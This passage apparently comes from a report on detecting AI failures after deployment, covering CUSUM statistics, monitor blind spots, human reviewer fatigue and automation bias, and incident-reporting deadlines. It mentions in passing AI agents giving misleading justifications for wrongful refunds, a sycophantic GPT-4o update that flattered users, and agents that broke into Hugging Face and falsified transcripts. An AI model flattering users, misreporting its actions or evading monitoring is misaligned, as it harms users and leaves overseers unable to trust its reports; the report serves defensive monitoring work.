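Without the reset at zero, a year of normal service at 1,000 checks a day would bring the total down to about −112. The agent would then have to misbehave for about 290 days just to bring it back to zero.

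A simpler method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest result or batch. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this discards information from earlier results, which matters most when the change is small.

### How long detection takes

Two quantities determine how quickly an operator can detect a change. One is the average number of checks between false alarms when nothing has changed, written γ. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the results look after the change:

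D = Σ p₁(x) log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))

This is also the average amount each check adds to the score after the change, before any resets. For the refund agent, it is 0.002 × 0.6931 − 0.998 × 0.0010015, or about 0.00039.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that the smallest achievable average delay is roughly log(γ)/D, and that CUSUM achieves it. He measured the delay for a change that comes at the worst possible moment, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first worst-case theory of the problem. The formula makes sense if D is the evidence gained per check and log(γ) is the evidence needed to justify an alarm.

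With one false alarm per million checks, log(γ) is 13.8 and the formula gives about 36,000 checks, or 36 days at 1,000 checks a day. A larger operator that runs 100,000 checks a day and also wants 1,000 days between false alarms needs a γ of 100 million. The formula then gives about 48,000 checks, or about half a day.

These figures are too pessimistic, because the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. A limit of log(γ) guarantees the chosen interval between false alarms but can be much higher than necessary. Under a standard approximation, a limit of 13.8 would give the smaller shop a false alarm about once in four billion checks, or once in 11,000 years. Lowering the limit to about 5.5 gives the intended one false alarm per million checks and cuts the delay by two thirds.

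| Checks a day | Delay from the formula | Estimated delay with a tuned limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36,000 checks (36 days) | 12,000 checks (12 days) |
| 100,000 | 48,000 checks (half a day) | 24,000 checks (6 hours) |

Operators should therefore find the limit by a closer approximation or by simulation, as *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) does for yes-or-no results. The formula is still a good guide to what affects the number of checks needed. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only about 12,000 checks, because the number grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. The size of the change has a much larger effect. The formula would give about 128,000 checks if the rate of wrongful refunds rose from 0.1% to 0.15% instead of 0.2%, and fewer than 1,000 if it rose to 1%.

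The shop could do almost as well by counting wrongful refunds each week. It would normally expect seven in 7,000 checks. Setting the alarm at 15 or more would give a false alarm about once in 175 weeks. If the rate doubled, the count would reach 15 in about 43% of weeks, so the alarm would take roughly 16 days on average. CUSUM's advantage grows for smaller changes. The weekly count would take about two months to detect a rise to 0.15%, while a CUSUM tuned to that change would take about one month.

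These figures assume that each check correctly identifies a wrongful refund. Suppose the shop feeds CUSUM the raw flags from its monitor, which has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. When the true rate of wrongful refunds doubles, the share of conversations flagged rises only from 5.08% to 5.15%. Detecting the change would then take about 225,000 checks, or more than seven months. If staff read the 50 or so flags a day and correctly discarded the false ones, detection would take about 15 days.

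Similar losses occur with more complex measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to detecting the token at which a model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors missed more than two thirds of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest, about the length of an average made-up passage. The main reason was that the learned score captured less than a quarter of the divergence that Itkin estimated was in the data. An operator that calculates a theoretical delay should therefore treat it as a target and measure what its own detector achieves.

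### How averages hide partial failures

Some failures affect only part of a system's traffic. Suppose a fault hits 0.8% of requests and raises their error rate from 2% to 20%. The overall error rate becomes

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20% ≈ 2.14%

Errors are ten times as common for the affected users, but the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.14%, which would look like an ordinary fluctuation on a chart.

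With one false alarm per million checks, a CUSUM tuned to the overall rate would need about 60,000 requests to detect the fault. A CUSUM applied only to the affected group would need about 40 of that group's requests, or about 5,000 requests across all groups.

The operator doesn't know in advance which group will be affected, so it has to watch many. If it watches 100 groups, false alarms must be 100 times rarer in each group to keep the total the same. This adds log(100)/D to the delay, or about 15 more affected requests, since D is about 0.3 within the affected group. Watching many groups therefore adds little delay, provided the operator has recorded the property that separates them, such as the server, the software version or the user's language. A very small group may still take weeks to produce 40 requests.

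Common drift detectors may miss a change that affects only a small subgroup of the data. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* when they introduced changes into randomly chosen subgroups of artificial data. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline for particular groups of patients.

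Splitting the data can also show whether an overall rise in failures comes from small increases across many categories or a large increase in one. If the shop's wrongful refunds have doubled for every kind of order, the cause is probably something shared, such as the agent's instructions. If they have risen twentyfold for gift cards and not at all for anything else, staff can start by checking how the agent handles gift cards.

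### Late labels

CUSUM requires each result to be labelled good or bad, and those labels may come late. Suppose the shop learns that a refund was wrongful only when its accounts team checks the order 30 days later. An alarm that requires 12 days of results then sounds after 42 days. Extra traffic can't shorten the 30-day wait, so even the larger shop, which needs only six hours of results, gets its alarm after more than 30 days.

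Rao and colleagues report that true labels for deployed systems are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Complaints arrive sooner but can mislead, because customers rarely complain about receiving money they were not owed. If the shop relied on complaints, its apparent error rate could fall while the agent became too generous.

The shop could track a measure that is available immediately and usually changes with the true error rate, such as the average age of refunded orders or the total it refunds each day. This can reveal a problem weeks earlier, but the measure can also change for reasons unrelated to errors, so staff still need to check a sample of orders thoroughly.

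### Changing users

An agent's failure rate can change even when the agent hasn't. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers ask for a refund after the 30-day limit and the agent wrongly grants 10% of those requests, so wrongful refunds occur in 0.1% of conversations. If 2% of customers ask too late after a holiday sale, the rate doubles to 0.2%. CUSUM would correctly signal the increase, but anyone who blamed a recent software update would be mistaken.

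The shop can separate the two explanations by tracking the share of late requests that the agent approves. That share stays at 10% if only the customers have changed. The shop can also replay a fixed set of old requests every day, since any lasting change in the answers must come from the system. The fixed set will miss failures on new kinds of request, so it can't replace checks on live conversations.

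Users and the agent can also influence each other. If customers tell one another that complaining works, more of them will complain, and the agent will pay out more often. Xie stresses that interactions with a deployed model are not independent, because people adapt to earlier answers, but the usual CUSUM calculations assume independence. With a limit of 5.5, eight wrongful refunds in quick succession would trigger the shop's alarm, and one persistent customer might account for all eight. The shop should count each customer once, or set its limit from real sequences of past conversations.

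### Baselines that absorb the drift

Many operators update their idea of normal so that old data don't cause false alarms. This can hide a slow failure. Suppose wrongful refunds rise from 0.1% to 0.2% over ten months, in equal monthly steps, and the shop compares each month with the one before. With 30,000 checks a month, it sees 30 wrongful refunds in the first month and 33 in the next. Chance alone moves such a count by five or six, so no monthly change looks significant, even though the count eventually doubles to 60.

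Comparing with the original month would reveal the doubling, but a CUSUM tuned to a doubling would climb steadily only after the rate passed about 0.144%, where the additions and subtractions balance. To catch smaller changes sooner, the shop could run another CUSUM tuned to a smaller rise and accept more false alarms or a longer delay.

Fixed baselines go out of date too. If the shop extends its refund limit to 60 days, the old definition of a wrongful refund no longer applies. It therefore makes sense to compare current results with both recent results, to catch sudden changes, and a trusted period, to catch slow ones. Staff should replace the trusted period only after they have explained why the results changed. Otherwise each update may accept a little more of the failure as normal.

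### Deciding what to measure

The refund example is easy because the shop knows which mistake to count. With free text, an operator may not know what will change. A narrow measure, such as the share of replies containing an apology, detects a change in apologies quickly but may miss everything else. A broad measure of how much the replies differ can detect more kinds of change, but it takes longer to detect each one.

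Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed monitors that choose what to measure as they go. This is risky with ordinary statistics, because anyone who keeps looking for differences will eventually find one by chance. Their method avoids the problem by treating each step as a bet:

1. The operator sets aside a reference sample from before any change. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough.
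2. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, and picks a score that should be higher if the guess is right.
3. It scores the new text and subtracts the average score of the reference sample. This difference is the return, r.
4. It updates its total with M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), where λ limits the size of the bet, and sounds an alarm when M_t reaches γ.

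If nothing has changed, the return averages about zero whatever method the monitor uses to guess. M then grows by only 1 per step on average, because each step adds a new stake of 1, so it takes at least about γ steps on average to reach γ. The guarantee becomes exact as the reference sample grows.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether a review mentioned ambiance. A fixed monitor given a description of the true change was slower, because the description poorly matched the numerical form of the reviews.

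Zhou and colleagues also tested the monitors on clinical notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists in San Francisco in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. Monitors that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, did best here because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes. The question-based monitor was slower, but its results were easier to act on because they showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or cut unnecessary content.

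The update was therefore an improvement, at least in those respects. As with anomaly detection on activations, the alarm shows only that something has changed. The experiments also used sudden and mostly large changes, so they are weaker evidence that the method would catch slow drift. However, the method compares new data with a fixed reference sample, so drift cannot shift the baseline.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

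In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

| Fault | Began | Affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September, still reaching one outside platform in mid-September |
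| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 to 28 August, Sonnet 4 to 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A code change exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back between 4 and 12 September |

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with the change. The first fix for the routing fault came 30 days after the fault began.

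Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because the evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults behind the decline also caused different symptoms on different platforms.

The routing fault was noticed late partly because it affected only some users. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the fault tended to affect the same people repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while others saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted each other.

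But dilution alone would not have hidden the fault for a month. If Sonnet 4 handled a million requests a day, with the invented error rates above, a CUSUM on the overall error rate would have needed about an hour and a half of traffic to detect the fault. Anthropic had the traffic, but it could not reliably measure whether each answer was good.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating user feedback. Live evaluations would be an improvement, but they could still miss a fault like the first one. In a test of 1,000 questions, about eight would go to the wrong servers. At the same invented error rates, those eight would add one or two errors to the usual 20. Anthropic would have to group the results by server to see the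 fault.

An easier check would have been to count short requests arriving at servers meant for long ones, without measuring quality. If this normally happened once in 100,000 requests, the CUSUM formula suggests that a rise to 0.8% would be detectable within about 300 requests. But someone would have had to think of this check beforehand, and it is much more obvious in hindsight.

Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an Anthropic notice saying that the decline in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. But according to the postmortem, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for days after that. When an operator finds a fault in one product, it should immediately check whether others received the same update.

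A similar pattern occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, each affecting different users. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. It reversed or fixed the changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

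The March bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Short tests would not trigger it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The April change told Claude to write less. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Such a drop is easy to miss because, if a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, two independent runs typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points by chance alone.

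The 2026 faults were in the products built around the model, and Anthropic says its API, the service developers connect to directly, was unaffected. The faults therefore don't show that the 2025 remedies failed, but they suggest that an operator needs to measure the version its customers use. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce quality.

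### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that affected users as a whole. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally scored well on the company's standard test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small group of users who tried the new version with those from other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users seemed to like it.

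The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Three days is fast compared with Anthropic's month, probably because everyone received the update and its flattery was obvious to anyone who disliked it. The A/B test had failed because its measures moved in a direction that OpenAI regarded as good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

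A CUSUM set to detect a fall in user ratings would have stayed at zero. An operator can run a second one to detect a rise, and look for the cause of any unexpected improvement. Here, a rise would not have been enough to identify the problem, because OpenAI wanted higher ratings and had trained the model partly on them. Once a developer trains a model to raise a metric, that metric is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The later account adds that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

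OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. The tests will catch a repeat of this problem, but expert testers are more useful for problems that nobody has written a test for.

The baseline was also faulty. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were a problem, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which can be true relative to the version it replaced. Anyone who used the March version as the baseline would have measured only the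 increase in sycophancy since then.

The problem lasted much longer than three days if measured from the March update. That month, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into them, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The restored version remained the default until OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Those cases don't show how often the model caused a crisis, or which version was responsible.

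Users' complaints were the main warning for both companies, but complaints are uneven evidence. Willison notes that claims of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, and people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it. An operator can get more from complaints by recording the product version and server behind each one, then tracking the complaint rate for each version and server as it would an error rate.

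After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable estimate from before the March update, that figure cannot show whether the rate had changed. By the CUSUM formula, detecting a later doubling of the rate would take about 51,000 checks if one false alarm is allowed per million checks, though a tuned alarm limit would need fewer.

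## Human review, escalation and reporting deadlines

Someone has to read each alarm, decide whether the failure is real, stop the system if necessary and tell the people affected. At the shop, the monitor took one day to raise an alarm, and people accounted for the other 42 days of the detection delay.

### Why reviewers overlook rare failures

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

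Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who almost always answer "nothing there" can start answering too quickly out of habit. People who expect to find nothing may also want stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect as a shift in this standard. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that is right, shorter shifts may help reviewers more than extra training.

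*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. Baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets in undercover tests, but the testers had hidden the items, so rarity was not the only cause.

Reading transcripts resembles medical screening in that the material stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical images with the signals used in older research on vigilance, which quickly disappeared. But a transcript reviewer looks for meaning rather than a shape, may spend minutes on each case, and can search for particular words. Reviewers probably miss more failures when failures are rare, but the 30% from the luggage experiment is not an estimate of how many they miss.

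Real failures can be very rare even among flagged transcripts. At the company with 10 million transcripts a day, about one flag in 1,050 was real. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag reads 96 in an eight-hour day and would see a real failure about once every 11 working days. With the automated second stage, one flag in 24 was real, so the same reviewer would see about four real failures a day. The second stage may therefore make reviewers more accurate as well as saving them time.

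Other remedies have a mixed record. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though target frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

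An operator could try starting each shift with a batch of old cases, many of them real failures, and showing reviewers the answers. It could also have two people read the most serious flags separately. If each misses 30% of the real failures and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if both become careless because real failures are rare, their errors won't be independent and the benefit will be smaller.

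### Repeated false alarms

Hospital staff hear so many false alarms that they may respond more slowly or ignore some, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues published a study of bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

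The following year, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported on about 210 hours of video from a children's hospital. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms they studied needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when more of these alarms had sounded in the previous two hours. This does not prove that the alarms caused the delay, because nurses may have been busier at those times.

Laboratory evidence makes a causal link more plausible. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were true, and most participants responded to roughly that share of alarms. If the shop's employee responded to 14% of flags because 14% were real, but could not tell which ones, the employee would take only 14% of the real ones seriously. Reading the conversations should improve on that, but only if the employee still reads them carefully.

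Alarm fatigue may affect transcript reviewers differently from nurses. A hospital alarm interrupts a nurse, but a flag waits in a queue, so a tired reviewer may open flags on time but dismiss them too quickly. Operators can check for this by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and why they close it. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators. They can reduce the number of cases by combining flags that have the same cause, such as 100 flags about one faulty instruction.

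### Deferring to an automated verdict

People also rely too much on automated judgements, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. All the students could see the same accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

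Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy in the most experienced group fell from 82% to 45%.

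Of the three effects, automation bias probably applies most directly to transcript review, because the reviewer also sees the evidence next to a machine's verdict. A high suspicion score may lead a reviewer to confirm a false alarm. A low score or a reassuring summary is the greater danger for detection, because it may lead the reviewer to miss a real failure. The agent's own explanation can have the same effect, as when the shop's employee accepted its claim that a late refund was a goodwill gesture.

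As a precaution, an operator can hide the score and summary until the reviewer has recorded an initial judgement. This takes longer, so the operator might do it only for the most serious flags and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers reach different conclusions when they can't see the score, the operator will know that the score is influencing them.

### How people supervise agents in practice

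There is less evidence about people supervising AI agents, and most of it is observational. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

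In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approved carelessly. But a user who rarely has a reason to refuse is in much the same position as a screener looking for rare targets.

Neither result measures how many harmful actions people failed to stop. Both also concern users watching their own tasks. These users know what they asked for and will notice if the work goes wrong. An employee who reviews strangers' transcripts lacks that knowledge, so an operator shouldn't assume its reviewers will step in as readily as experienced users do.

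### When an AI reads the flags first

An AI reviewer can read every flag and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Without an AI reviewer, the shop's employee reads 50 of the week's 575 flags and recognises three or four bad refunds. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 575 first and keeps 90% of the 80 real flags and 10% of the false ones. About 122 remain, including 72 real ones. If the employee reads 50 of these and still recognises half of the real ones, the shop will identify about 15 bad refunds a week.

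That benefit disappears if the AI reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent. If it accepts the goodwill explanation for 90% of the bad refunds, it passes on only eight real flags, along with the same 50 or so false ones. The employee reads 50 of about 58 flags, finds seven real ones and recognises three or four, as before. The shop is also worse informed, because an almost empty queue suggests that it has checked nearly everything.

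A reviewer model may miss the same failures as the agent it checks, even if it comes from another company. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study mainly used test questions rather than transcripts, so the 60% figure may not apply to monitoring.

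Giving the AI reviewer different evidence may help more than changing its model. In the shop, the reviewer could receive the delivery date and the refund policy but not the agent's explanation, which would also protect it from the kind of reasoning that misled Anthropic's offline monitor. People should also read some of the cases the reviewer dismissed, because otherwise nobody will see its mistakes.

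### Escalation

Escalation means passing a possible failure to someone with the knowledge or authority to deal with it. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, and the practitioners' uncertainty about what to do after detecting an anomaly shows that they need it for this stage too. An operator can settle most of the procedure before anything goes wrong:

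| Decision | What to settle in advance | How it adds delay otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the flag | A named person on each shift and a time limit for opening it | The flag waits in a shared queue |
| Who looks for related cases | A search of earlier flags before anyone closes a new one | Staff treat one repeated failure as several small ones |
| Who may stop the system | What the person on call can block or pause without approval | The agent keeps running while staff look for a manager |
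| What evidence to keep | Which records to copy and who can suspend automatic deletion | Investigators have to work from partial logs |
| Whom to tell outside | Contacts at affected organisations, suppliers and regulators | Managers debate whether the incident counts before anyone sends a warning |

Handing a case from one person to another takes time even when every decision is quick. Suppose a case passes through four people who each check their messages once a day, at unrelated times. Each handover takes half a day on average, so the case takes two days on average and up to four. An urgent flag should therefore go directly to someone who can stop the agent.

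OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June failed at two of these steps. The on-call staff let the run continue, and the leaders who handled the next alert did not consider the message board. AISI's staff, by contrast, stopped every run before they knew the full extent of the problem.

Operators can stop some of an agent's actions and leave the rest running. At the shop, 100 bad refunds a week at $60 each cost about $36 an hour. If replacing the agent with staff would cost $200 an hour, the shop should leave it running but hold its refunds for approval. An agent that might be attacking other people's computers could do far more damage in an hour, so the person on call should be able to shut it down on a reasonable suspicion. A sensible rule is to let one person stop such an agent but require a second person to restart it.

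Evidence can disappear while people are deciding what to do. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission warns that information about what happened before an incident is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of it. Staff should copy the transcripts, network logs, model version, instructions and monitor settings before they change anything, because later analysis may depend on them, as Anthropic's reruns did.

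Companies also need to keep logs for at least as long as it realistically takes to detect a failure. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping automatically generated logs from high-risk systems, though these rules do not yet apply. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, so a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence before finding the incident.

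Operators should tell the people affected about a failure before the investigation is complete. An early warning needs to include what the agent did, which systems it reached and what the recipient should check.

### Legal deadlines in December 2026

Several laws and codes limit how long a company may wait before it tells the authorities.

| Rule | Who must report | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Time limit |
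|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force and enforceable | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | In use, voluntary | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Formally in force, but linked rules are postponed | Awareness of the incident | 2 to 15 days |
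| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 55 is the more relevant of the two EU duties for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following the code or by other means. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter.

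The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets four deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

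The first report must cover the harm and the known chain of events, but the root cause analysis can come later. This is a good division because a company doesn't have to commit to an explanation too early, as Anthropic did in July.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education or medical devices. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) treats it as separate from Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

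It is doubtful whether Article 73 binds anyone yet, and it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement agreed in July is limited to Chapter III, which does not include Article 73. But Chapter III contains the rules that define high-risk systems, and those now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

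California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their published safety frameworks. The law may cover few companies, because developers often don't reveal how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the computing threshold as of late January.

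The law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
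- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

The break-in at Hugging Face would most naturally fall under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. In California it could probably qualify only under the last category, because it injured nobody and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but lawyers could disagree about whether that was the kind of deception required. A company may therefore have to report an incident under the EU code but not in California.

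### What a deadline from awareness cannot do

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident limits how long the company can take to disclose it, but not how long it takes to detect it. These laws would not cover the shop's agent, but under a similar 15-day limit the shop would have had to report by 29 July, six days before it told the payment company. The limit would not have shortened the 43 days the shop took to recognise the failure.

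A reporting deadline that starts at awareness has even less effect on the incidents that took longest to find. For Anthropic's January incident, a five-day limit would have started in August, so even a report sent within the hour would have reached the authorities more than half a year after the attack. In the Philadelphia case, such a deadline could have shortened only the part of the 81 days that came after Anthropic found the tip.

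When the reporting period starts also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May could not have known about the Hugging Face break-in, which had not yet happened. But if an employee sees the harm itself and fails to recognise it, a company could argue that the period has not started. An operator should record when someone first opened each flag, so that it can't later choose the most convenient date.

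Legislators could instead count the deadline from the incident itself. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53's deadline this way in its analysis, as 15 days from the incident, although the enacted deadline is 15 days from discovery. Under the committee's version, a report on Anthropic's January attack would have been overdue by February, months before anyone at the company knew about the attack.

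A reporting deadline that runs from the date of the incident would give companies a reason to look for failures sooner. It would also penalise a company that searched its old records and reported what it found. It is therefore probably better to start the deadline when the company discovers the failure, provided that the law separately requires companies to look for failures.

### Duties to look for incidents

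The EU code requires developers that sign it to monitor their models after release, including in their own products. They must consider methods such as collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and monitoring chains of thought that outsiders cannot see. To find serious incidents, they must also review sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and tell users and other companies how to report problems.

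These duties address detection delay directly, but the code does not specify what share of activity a developer must check or how soon it must read its records, and it presents the monitoring methods as examples. Several of these methods depend on someone outside the developer noticing a problem first. They would not have worked well in Anthropic's case, because the affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected the attacks.

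The code also leaves a gap before a model's release. It requires developers to track and report incidents throughout a model's life, but it defines post-market monitoring as starting when the model goes on the market. Anthropic's internal research model attacked a real company during testing, and an incident like that could fall under the reporting duty before the main monitoring duty begins.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after release according to a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template. Like Article 73, this duty will matter more once the postponed rules apply.

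SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. By default, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months. The law covers internal use, where some of the 2026 failures occurred, but each company sets its own standard of monitoring, so a company can comply with little monitoring if that is all it commits to.

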